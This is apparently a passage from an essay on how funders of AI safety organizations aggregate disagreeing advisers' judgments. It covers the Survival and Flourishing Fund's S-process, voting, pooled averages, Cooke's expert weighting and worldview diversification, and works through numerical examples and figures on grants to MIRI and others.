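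A simplified case shows how one strong supporter can outweigh a lukewarm panel. Suppose six Recommenders control $100,000 each. One values a dollar for organization X at 10 units, and the other five value it at nothing. Each of those five has a different favourite, where they value a dollar at 5 units and everyone else values it at nothing. All six value a dollar for organization Y at 3 units. For every $100,000 an organization receives, the value of giving it another dollar falls by 1 unit.

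If each Recommender spends on whatever they value most, X and the five favourites get $100,000 each, and Y gets nothing. But the panel values Y at 3 on average, X at about 1.7 and each favourite at about 0.8, so a funder who averaged the curves would start with Y. If the five Recommenders had more than $200,000 each, the value of their favourites would fall to 3, and they would begin sending some money to Y.

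The S-process differs from Open Philanthropy's committee because its curves account for money from other people. If two of five committee members thought an organization should get $1 million and the rest thought it should get nothing, averaging would give it $400,000. In an S-process with the same total budget, those two could together give it the full $1 million if they had nothing better to spend it on.

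The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about. Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant, but doing so doesn't veto it. In 2024, at least two disendorsed the grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which still received a recommendation of $119,000, all from the Freedom Track.

The fund does give averaging a small role. It combines everyone's curves with equal weight into a simulated adviser, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which recommended about 9% of the money in 2024 and 10% in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures for 2025 show how the choice of rule can affect an organization:

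| Organization | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $286,000 | $47,000 | $48,000 | $402,000 | $783,000 |

MIRI got nearly all its money from one track, while FAR AI got almost three-quarters from the simulated average. Of the 88 entries in the full table, 33 had support from only one of the three tracks.

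Like the sums for PIBBSS, these figures may exaggerate the disagreement. The simulated average may have left out MIRI because the Freedom Track was already funding it. MIRI's figure from the Main Track may be low because two of that track's six members, Soares and Malo Bourgon, were senior staff at MIRI and a conflict of interest kept them from supporting it.

Tallinn's trust in his advisers had a large effect. In 2025, the Freedom Track's three members recommended $13.99 million, compared with a forecast of $2–4 million for their track, while the Fairness Track's three members recommended $1.8 million. The year before, the totals were much closer, at $3.29 million and $2.26 million. A donor who uses the S-process still has to decide whose judgment to trust, even without deciding which view of AI is correct, and people who disagree about AI may also disagree about whom to trust.

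Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track in both 2024 and 2025, so comparing its recommendations across those years gives a rough check on how stable its advice was. The track recommended $213,000 for the Topos Institute in 2024 and $211,000 in 2025, while its figure for MIRI rose from $54,000 to $1,561,000. Occasion noise probably doesn't explain most of that rise. The track directed about four times as much money in 2025, and a new rule favoured applicants who agreed to take some of their funding as a matching pledge, paid only if other donors also gave. Most of the money recommended for MIRI that year was a matching pledge. MIRI's plans or the track's third member may also have changed.

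Between 2019 and February 2026, the fund organized about $152 million in gifts and grants, including $35 million for 2025, according to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki.

### Votes and separate budgets

The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020, has its managers vote on applications. Unlike the S-process, voting can favour an organization that every manager moderately likes over one that a single manager strongly supports. Suppose five managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund pays if the average reaches 2.5. An application with five scores of 3 succeeds. One with a 5 and four 0s averages 1 and fails, though its supporter may think it the best application.

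A funder can also give an adviser, often called a regrantor, a separate budget to spend without persuading anyone. Open Philanthropy tried this with the researcher Carl Shulman while also running a programme for "external investigators", in which he took part too. Its own decision-makers discussed the investigators' recommendations in detail before paying. Shulman could therefore fund an unusual idea from his separate budget on his own judgment, but would have had to defend it to the decision-makers if he recommended it through the programme.

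Some money passes through several layers of delegation. In 2024, Tallinn's Recommenders proposed $90,000 for Manifund, a platform that gives individual regrantors their own budgets, and $530,000 for another grantmaker, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. A rater who likes Manifund is assessing the regrantors' judgment, and may know nothing about the projects that will eventually get the money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes "speculation grants" before a round ends, so applicants don't have to wait for the Recommenders. In 2024, a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and normative theory had been awarded a speculation grant of $480,000, but the round later produced a recommendation of only $32,000. Under the fund's rules, the laboratory was to receive the larger amount.

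### Polling other experts before a risky programme

Rules that let one enthusiast spend money are more dangerous when a grant could do harm. If several funders can each act alone, one who overestimates the benefits is enough for a harmful project to go ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

In 2023, a team at Open Philanthropy wanted to invite proposals for better ways to measure what language models can do. Good measurements could help governments and companies anticipate danger, but the team worried that the measurements could also attract investment and help developers make their models more capable. The programme officer in charge expected the work to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, but thought the benefits outweighed this. She sent a survey to 47 fairly senior people who worked full time on existential risk from AI. She tried to include the main schools of thought,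 and named academics, company staff, policy specialists and MIRI.

Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive overall, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. At first, only 16 had liked the plan, and 11 had felt torn. Soares, who had no view either way, thought that such tests might give people a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to alarming results. Another respondent's support depended on the team not paying for large training runs that would teach models to act as agents.

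Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of 47 (53%) would still have been in favour. But the survey wasn't anonymous, and the person asking was influential in AI safety funding, had chosen the sample and had already said that she wanted to go ahead. One commenter argued that an independent party should have run it. She also told respondents to ignore other uses of the money. One supporter thought there was about an even chance that the person asking had something better to work on, so a favourable answer didn't mean that the programme was the best use of her time.

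The team went ahead and split the original plan into two requests for proposals. It had used divided opinion only to check whether to act, and its staff still chose what to fund. The poll tested for opposition in a way that the S-process doesn't, because a disendorsement in the S-process has no fixed weight.

### What the published records leave out

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists most of the organizations it recommended, but not the ones it turned down. If a group is missing from the list, every Recommender may have disliked it, it may have narrowly missed out, or it may never have applied. Estimates of agreement based on the list alone will also have the range restriction problem described earlier for grant reviews.

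A group's lack of a grant may not reflect the advisers' opinions of it. Good Ventures, which supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, told Open Philanthropy's staff that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Staff could look for other donors for such groups, but a reader of the grants database couldn't tell whether a group lacked a grant because of the donor or because of a low rating.

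The effect of the choice of rule is even harder to work out. If Open Philanthropy had given MIRI nothing in 2017, other donors might have filled part of the gap, or some of MIRI's researchers might have moved to AI companies. Nobody reran the 2025 round with a vote in place of the S-process. The fund could now do so on paper, because its app works from the Recommenders' own curves.

Those curves could also show much more about why the raters disagreed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets Recommenders share their own inputs, both initial and final, if they protect colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy. If the twelve Recommenders from one round released theirs, an analyst could look for camps in the initial curves and measure how far each person's curves moved after discussion. Watson and Mowshowitz could add a two-year comparison for every organization that applied twice.

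## Whether to average, weight or split the budget

Open Philanthropy's committee averaged its members' budgets, while the S-process lets a single enthusiast send money to a favourite. The earlier example of Organizations P and T illustrates how these two rules can divide the same money quite differently. One rater, the optimist, is 80% confident in prosaic methods and values P at 8.2 and T at 2.0. The other, the pessimist, is 20% confident in them and values P at 2.8 and T at 5.0.

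### Averaging the values

A linear pool is a weighted average of several people's estimates of a probability or value. According to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), Francis Galton was one of the first to combine forecasts, and Stone later described the method as a weighted average of experts' probability distributions. Galton's version gives every estimate equal weight.

With equal weights, P gets (8.2 + 2.8)/2 = 5.5 and T gets (2.0 + 5.0)/2 = 3.5. The funder would get the same values by averaging the raters' confidence to 50% and using the payoffs they agree on:

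$$V_P = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5, \qquad V_T = 6 - 5 \times 0.5 = 3.5.$$

The two methods agree because each organization's value is linear in confidence. They can give different results if the raters dispute the payoffs. Suppose the optimist thinks P is worth 10 if prosaic methods suffice, and the pessimist thinks it is worth 4. They value P at 8.2 and 1.6, which average 4.9. But if the funder averages their confidence and their payoffs separately, P comes out at 4.0. The first calculation keeps each rater's beliefs together, while the second mixes the optimist's confidence with the pessimist's doubts about P. The second makes sense only if the funder thinks a rater could easily be right about whether prosaic methods suffice and wrong about the payoffs, or vice versa.

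Some statisticians prefer a geometric pool, which multiplies the n experts' probabilities, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that geometric pooling tends to concentrate probability where the experts agree. The choice of pool can change the result a great deal. In Rosenberg and colleagues' eight-week project, the median skeptic started with a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe and the median concerned participant with 25%. The linear pool of those two numbers is 12.6% and the geometric pool is 1.8%.

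The geometric pool has the advantage of giving the same result whether the funder pools the forecasts before or after new evidence arrives. If the evidence is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, the geometric pool rises to 15% either way. The linear pool rises to 59% if the funder pools first, but only to 39% if each expert updates first and the funder then averages the forecasts equally. To get 59% the second way, the funder would also have to raise the concerned participant's weight from 50% to 76%, because she found the evidence less surprising. So a funder who starts with equal weights and keeps them after one side has predicted events better is ignoring part of the evidence.

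### When averaging goes wrong

Averaging ranks can favor a different agenda than averaging values. Suppose two raters are 30% confident in prosaic methods and a third is 80% confident. The two at 30% narrowly prefer T, by 4.5 to 3.7, so T has the better average rank. But P has the higher average value, 5.2 against 3.7, because the third rater prefers P much more strongly.

A form with a lowest and highest score also distorts the average. In the earlier case where P does harm if prosaic methods fail, the pessimist values P at −0.4 and the optimist at 7.4, so its true average is 3.5, equal to T's. On a form that runs from 1 to 10, the pessimist has to enter 1, which raises P's average to 4.2 and puts it ahead of T. The upper limit distorts the average too. A rater who thinks a group is worth 100 can only give it a 10, and if another rater gives it a 1, it will lose to a group that both rate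 at 6.

But removing the limits makes exaggeration more tempting. If the pessimist reports T's value as 10 instead of 5, T's average rises to 6 and T overtakes P. The median is harder to manipulate, but it is unstable when a panel has two camps. With three optimists and two pessimists, P's median value is 8.2. Replacing one optimist with a pessimist lowers the median to 2.8, while the mean only falls from 6.0 to 5.0.

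In the six-rater table, organization 5 has the highest average, at 5, while all the others average 4. Averaging therefore selects it, even though camp A prefers organization 1 and camp B prefers organization 3. It may still be the right choice. If each point on the scale is a fixed amount of good and the funder thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, organization 1 has an even chance of being worth 6 or 2, for an expected value of 4, while organization 5 is worth 5 whichever camp is right.

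But suppose each extra point means twice as much good. A score of 6 is then worth 64 units, a 5 is worth 32 and a 2 is worth 4. Organization 1 now averages 34 units and beats organization 5's 32. The researchers in Sempere's exercises thought some items were many thousands of times as valuable as others, so raters may well be representing enormous differences with only a few points. The funder should ask for values in a stated unit before deciding that a compromise is best.

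### How many raters a panel really has

Equal weights treat each rater as a separate source of information. Suppose every rater's error has variance *σ*², and any two raters' errors correlate at *ρ*. The error in the average of *n* raters then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}.$$

Independent raters would do equally well with a panel of only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

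Ten raters whose errors correlate at 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent raters. A hundred count as 1.98, and adding more never brings the total above two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show more generally that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

The formula requires the correlation between raters' errors. The correlation between their ratings isn't a substitute, since good raters' scores should correlate when some organizations are better than others. Measuring the errors would require knowing the correct ratings, and nobody knows those for safety organizations.

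Researchers who use AI models as judges can check the answers, so they can measure how much the judges' errors correlate. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), five AI judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes, and adding four more raised that by only 0.22. That paper suggests the problem may be particular to AI judges, so a funder shouldn't apply its numbers to a panel of people. The comparison between families is still a useful analogy for camps, because a judge from a new family usually adds more than another from a family already on the panel.

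### One vote per camp

If members of a camp share errors, a funder could average the scores within each camp and then give each camp one vote. Suppose a panel has seven optimists and three pessimists, and errors correlate at 0.5 within each camp but are unrelated between camps. The panel is then equivalent to 2.9 independent raters with one vote per rater, and 3.2 with one vote per camp. The gain is modest, and the assumption that the camps' errors are unrelated is generous, because camps that give opposite answers to a yes-or-no crux can't both be wrong about it.

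The change in the panel's opinion is larger. One vote per rater gives an average confidence of 62% in prosaic methods and values of 6.6 for P and 2.9 for T, while one vote per camp gives 50% and the earlier values of 5.5 and 3.5. A funder might prefer one vote per camp if the optimists outnumber the pessimists only because AI companies employ more safety researchers than theoretical institutes do. However, a camp might also be larger because more people looked at the evidence independently and found its case convincing, and one vote per camp discards that information.

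People can also define the camps to their own advantage. The three pessimists might point out that one of them wants more theory, another wants governments to stop AI development, and the third wants to make people more intelligent first. If the funder accepts that these are three camps, the pessimists get three votes and the optimists get one. Without anyone changing a belief, average confidence falls to 35% and T moves ahead of P, by 4.25 to 4.15.

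Informal schemes for sorting safety researchers show how open the grouping is to dispute. MIRI belongs to one of two groups in Kosoy's scheme but forms one of five clusters in the LessWrong list. If each group got equal votes, MIRI's cluster would get a fifth of them under the LessWrong scheme, but would share half of them with other theorists under Kosoy's. As in the earlier search for camps, a funder should use crux answers to fix the groups before anyone sees a rating. Since the raters have stated how confident they are, the funder could also skip the votes, choose its own probability for the crux and use the panel only to estimate the payoffs.

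### Weights from a forecasting record

Instead of counting heads or camps, a funder could give more weight to people who have been right before. The best-known way to do this is Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes how it works:

1. Experts answer test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers, but the experts don't.
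2. For each question, an expert usually gives three values. The truth should fall below the lowest 5% of the time, below the middle one half the time, and above the highest 5% of the time.
3. A calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits those percentages, and an information score rewards narrow ranges.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

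Early tests were biased toward Cooke's weights because researchers scored the weights on the same questions they had used to calculate them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies tested this way.

Colson and Cooke ran a fairer test on 33 later studies. They calculated the weights from some of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, Cooke's method beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that multiplies calibration by information. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since its calibration was worse than that of equal weights. Cooke invented the method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but the calibration finding counts against it.

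Other researchers removed one question at a time, with mixed results. In the earliest of these tests, Clemen found that Cooke's weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke object that this procedure is biased, because removing a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight for the test on that question.

Cooke's weights tend to be very unequal. Across the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's (geometric mean). Calleo found in simulations that the standard version, which chooses the cut-off to maximize the combined forecast's score, put nearly all the weight on one or two experts. That version did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. A version without a cut-off, which gave every expert some weight, reduced the forecasting error by about 13% to 19%.

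In the two-rater example, P stays ahead as long as the optimist has more than about 26% of the weight, so the ranking is fairly safe under equal weights. If the rule can give one expert nearly all the weight, the ranking depends on whose record looks slightly better.

Ten test questions, a common number in these studies, may be too few to detect differences in calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's objection that an analyst would need 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1. The questions also provide less information if the same unexpected event affects the answers to many of them. In three studies on terrorism, political violence and oil markets, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates changed considerably with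 his assumptions.

AI safety forecasts are vulnerable to this problem. AI beat expectations on all four AI benchmarks in the 2022 forecasting tournament, so a forecaster could have done well on every one just by expecting faster progress. If errors across questions correlated at 0.5, four such questions would provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

#### What a good record would show

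A long record can also measure the wrong skill. As of March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants and scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports a Brier score of 0.217. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. Staff were reasonably well calibrated, except that events they called at least 90% likely, of which there were only eight, happened just over half the time.

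The people who made the predictions usually scored them too. About half the predictions covered two years or less, and many were about things like whether a group would hire staff. Others were about opinions, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years, or an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Someone could be excellent at predicting which work colleagues will admire and still be wrong about alignment.

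As described earlier, the tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The groups of participants also differed little in accuracy, which leaves little basis for weighting their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. A funder would therefore have gained far more by combining the forecasts than by working out which group to trust, at least on those short-term questions.

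The biggest obstacle to record-based weights is that opposed camps often make similar predictions about the near future, which is also why the good behaviour of today's models didn't settle the crux. If the optimists gave that behaviour a 95% chance and the pessimists 90%, seeing it should move a funder who started with equal weights to only 51% for the optimists. Record-based weights become useful when the camps have made clearly different predictions, and the funder can ask them in advance for predictions on which they differ.

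### Dividing the money

A funder can split its budget between P and T instead of choosing one. Such a portfolio funds agendas that pay off under different assumptions, and the best split depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money diminishes.

Suppose the good an organization does grows with the square root of its funding, so that four times the money does twice the good. If P gets a share *x* of the budget, the pooled value of the portfolio is

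$$5.5\sqrt{x} + 3.5\sqrt{1-x}.$$

This is highest when another dollar would do equal good at P and T, which happens when their shares are proportional to the squares of their values. The squares are 30.25 and 12.25, so P should get 71% of the budget and T 29%.

The funder could instead give each rater half the budget. If each ignored the other, the optimist would give P 94% of his half and the pessimist would give it 24% of hers, so P would get 59% of the budget. But each might adjust for what the other funds. The optimist would then put his whole half into P and the pessimist would put her whole half into T, splitting the budget evenly. The table shows how far each rule falls short of the best possible division, according to the pooled values and according to each rater.

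| Rule | Share to P | Share to T | Loss by pooled values | Loss by the optimist's values | Loss by the pessimist's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the organization with the higher average | 100% | 0% | 15.6% | 2.8% | 51.1% |
| Divide by the pooled values | 71% | 29% | 0% | 5.3% | 11.9% |
| Half the budget each, ignoring the other rater | 59% | 41% | 0.8% | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| Half the budget each, allowing for the other rater | 50% | 50% | 2.4% | 14.5% | 3.8% |

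In this example, splitting the budget between the raters loses only 0.8% or 2.4% by the pooled values. It also removes any reason for the pessimist to exaggerate T's value, because she can't gain control of the optimist's half. By the pessimist's values, funding P alone wastes more than half of what the budget could achieve.

The funder should split the budget because returns diminish. If each dollar given to an agenda did as much good as the last, the funder should give everything to P, even if the raters disagreed as much as before. That would be worth 5.5, compared with 4.9 for giving P 71% and 4.5 for an even split. If both raters were instead 50% confident and agreed about everything, diminishing returns would still justify giving T 29%.

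A very cautious funder might split the money for a different reason. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* compares a decision-maker who maximizes expected value, and so backs a single cause, with one who guards against the worst case and splits the money equally. In the example with constant returns, a funder who gave 36% to P and 64% to T would get 4.2 units of good whether or not prosaic methods sufficed. Backing only P would bring 10 units if they sufficed and 1 if they didn't. Anyone who trusts the pooled values would give up a lot of expected good for that guarantee. The split also doesn't depend on what the raters believe about the crux.

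Some of the spreading also comes from the choice of a square-root curve, which makes the first dollar to any organization extremely valuable. With a gentler curve, T can get nothing. Suppose the next dollar is worth 5.5 at P and 3.5 at T, and each value falls by 1 for every $100,000 that organization receives. P should then get the first $200,000, and the funder should divide only the money beyond that, so T gets nothing if the budget is $200,000 or less.

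The best split also depends on what other donors have given. On the square-root curve, if P already has nine times as much funding as T, another dollar does almost twice as much good at T, even though P has the higher pooled value. A small donor in that position should give everything to T. This helps balance funding across the whole field, so the donor's own giving doesn't need to be balanced.

### Kitcher and worldview diversification

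The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the related argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community may do better if some of its members pursue a theory that most of them think is less promising. Suppose ten researchers are looking for a cure. If they all use the favoured method, they have a 60% chance of success. If eight use it, their chance is 58%, and the other two have a 15% chance with a different method. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one method succeeds is about 64%. But if each researcher chose the more promising method, nobody would try the other one.

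Kitcher's argument also depends on diminishing returns, with the last two researchers adding very little to the favoured method. The argument gives a funder a reason to support a theoretical group even when most of its advisers prefer empirical work, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI. It doesn't justify funding every unpopular agenda, because if the other method had only a 2% chance of working, moving two people to it would lower the total.

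Open Philanthropy used a broader version of this idea to divide money among causes. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines the practice as putting significant resources behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as work on farm animal welfare or global catastrophic risks. These beliefs can concern values and methods as well as facts.

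He takes seriously the case for backing a single worldview. A charity doesn't go bankrupt if a grant fails, so it has less reason than an investor to hedge. If one worldview looks far better than the rest in expectation, the funder should perhaps just back it. He still favors splitting the budget because he finds several worldviews roughly comparable and thinks returns diminish steeply. For causes such as AI risk, he roughly guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

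Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. Giving all the money to the best one would do 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while dividing it equally would do 5 + 9 = 14. If Karnofsky's rate holds at every level of funding, the total is highest, at 15.7, when the best worldview gets about 53% of the money. His rate would also slightly change the division between P and T, to 66% and 34%.

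He added an argument from fairness. People with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might agree that anyone who ended up with most of the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. He also wanted staff with knowledge of several fields, so that the organization could change direction if its views changed. He didn't recommend the practice to someone giving $100,000 a year.

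Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, puts more emphasis on values. The organization holds that some moral views have no common scale, so it generally divides money according to how credible each worldview seems, and it accepts that this won't maximize impact by any single standard.

This argument is weaker within AI safety. Coefficient Giving's four worldviews include one devoted to global catastrophic risks, and most AI safety camps would fit inside it. The optimist and the pessimist both want to prevent a catastrophe, and they can state the value of P and T in the same unit. Their main dispute is about facts, so a funder can compare the two organizations by choosing a probability. When a disagreement is about values, such as whether to put reducing suffering ahead of preventing extinction, separate budgets may be fairer than an average that assumes a common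 unit.

### Bargains between camps

Separate budgets can leave both camps worse off than a deal would. Suppose camps A and B from the six-rater table each control one grant, and an organization that gets both grants does twice as much good. Without a deal, camp A funds organization 1 and camp B funds organization 3, and each camp values the two grants together at 6 + 2 = 8. If both fund organization 5, which averaging also picked, each values the result at 10, so both should want to agree to it.

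The camps would need some way to enforce the deal. If camp B keeps its promise but camp A secretly funds organization 1, camp A gets 11 by its own values and camp B gets 7 by its own. Camp A could also bargain harder from the start by insisting on splitting its grant equally between organizations 1 and 5 while camp B gives everything to organization 5. Camp A would then get 10.5 and camp B 8.5, which is still better for camp B than no deal.

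*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) objects that if a funder lets its worldviews negotiate, the values they settle on will depend on arbitrary things such as each side's bargaining position and stubbornness. It suggests that many funders would probably do better to decide how much they value each outcome and then maximize the total value. That advice suits one donor with several advisers, but two donors who each own their money have to bargain anyway.

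Separate budgets are hardest to justify when the work could do harm. Suppose P would do 20 units of harm if prosaic methods failed, because it would help developers build dangerous systems sooner. The optimist still values P at 4, while the pessimist values it at −14. A funder who averages the two values gets −5 and would reject P, but the optimist would fund it if he controlled half the budget.

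The pessimist could respond by paying for a campaign to undo P's work, and the two grants might largely cancel out. Both raters would probably prefer to spend the money on something they agree on. Giving everyone a veto would prevent this waste but would also let one mistaken rater block good work. Some pessimists think most research on current models is harmful. A better rule is to let raters spend freely only on projects that nobody scores below zero. The funder would decide on the other projects itself, using an average that includes the negative scores.

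### Whether to favour contested proposals

Some people argue that a funder should seek out applications that its reviewers disagree about, because a brilliant but strange proposal may get some 10s and some 2s while a safe one gets a 7 from everyone. In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) describe several schemes based on this idea. One gives each panel member a wildcard to fund an application that the others dislike. Another funds everything the panel agrees is excellent, then draws lots among applications that only some reviewers rated highly.

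Barnett and colleagues tested whether applications that reviewers disagreed about led to better research. They studied 227 biomedical applications that had won funding between 1999 and 2006, out of 2,063 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The typical panel had ten reviewers, who gave scores from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). Barnett and colleagues counted citations up to 2014 and adjusted them for field and year of publication.

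Applications with better average scores earned more citations, and the top-scoring ones earned about twice the average for their field. Disagreement did not predict citations, whether the researchers measured it by the standard deviation of the scores or by the gap between the highest and lowest. Contested applications also did not produce more failures and great successes. If anything, their citations varied slightly less than those of other applications.

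This is evidence against favoring applications that reviewers disagree about, but the study could hardly have found a strong application that only one reviewer rated highly, because its data covered only funded applications. Lower scores were better, so an application with nine scores of 3 and one of 1 would average 2.8 and probably be rejected. One with nine scores of 1.5 and one of 4 would average 1.75 and might well be funded. The study's figures fit this pattern, since the standard deviation of an application's scores correlated at 0.80 with its worst score and at only 0.05 with its best. Barnett and colleagues therefore mostly tested whether one poor score among good ones is a good sign.

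The researchers had only summary statistics for each panel, so they couldn't look for panels that had split into two groups. Few applications had very large disagreements, so the estimates for those are highly uncertain. Citations are also a poor guide to whether research prevents a catastrophe. The researchers suggest that disagreement about an application's goals may be more promising than disagreement about its methods, since a dispute over methods may just mean that the proposed project won't work. That is close to the difference between a crux and a doubt about competence, and a funder could ask raters to score goals and methods separately.

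Disagreement is more clearly valuable when a small grant can show who is right. Suppose half the panel thinks a new group is worth 10 and half thinks it is worth nothing, while an established group is certainly worth 6. If the funder has to choose now, and returns are constant, the established group is the better choice because the new group's expected value is only 5. If the funder can instead spend 20% of the budget on the new group, learn which half of the panel was right, and give the rest to the better group, the result is 10 if the new group is good and 4.8 if it isn't, for an average of 7.4. This works for questions that early results can answer, such as whether a team can get its method running. A disagreement about systems far more capable than today's may not be resolved before the funder has to spend the money.

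### Matching the rule to the cause

A funder can put these results together in a procedure:

1. **Get comparable numbers.** Ask every rater how much good the next $100,000 would do, in a stated unit. Allow scores below zero and don't set a maximum. If the disagreement mostly disappears, the raters had been answering different questions, and the funder can average the new scores.
2. **Average out random error and taste.** If raters contradict themselves when they score again, or differ in ways that nothing they believe explains, give them equal weights and add more of them. Correct for generosity if they rated different organizations.
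3. **Don't average a crux without looking at it.** If crux answers predict the ratings, average within each camp to reduce the noise, and ask both camps what each organization would be worth under each answer. Then apply one probability for the crux, which the funder should write down before it sees the scores. It can start from 50% if it has no view, and adjust if one camp's predictions turn out better.
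4. **Check how much the probability matters.** P stays ahead of T at anything above 36%, so a funder unsure whether to say 50% or 70% doesn't need to settle the question to rank them.
5. **Divide the money by its likely returns.** Estimate how quickly extra funding loses its value at each organization, and count what other funders will give. Fund only the best option if the grant is too small to change the returns.
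6. **Use separate budgets for different values, or where raters have reason to exaggerate.** Encourage the raters to make deals, and keep projects that anyone scores below zero out of their individual budgets.

Often the funder won't know why its raters disagree, because it has too few of them or asked each only once. Equal weights on comparable values are then a sensible default. They reduce random error, and if the raters fall into two hidden camps of similar size, equal weights amount to giving the crux a probability of about 50%.
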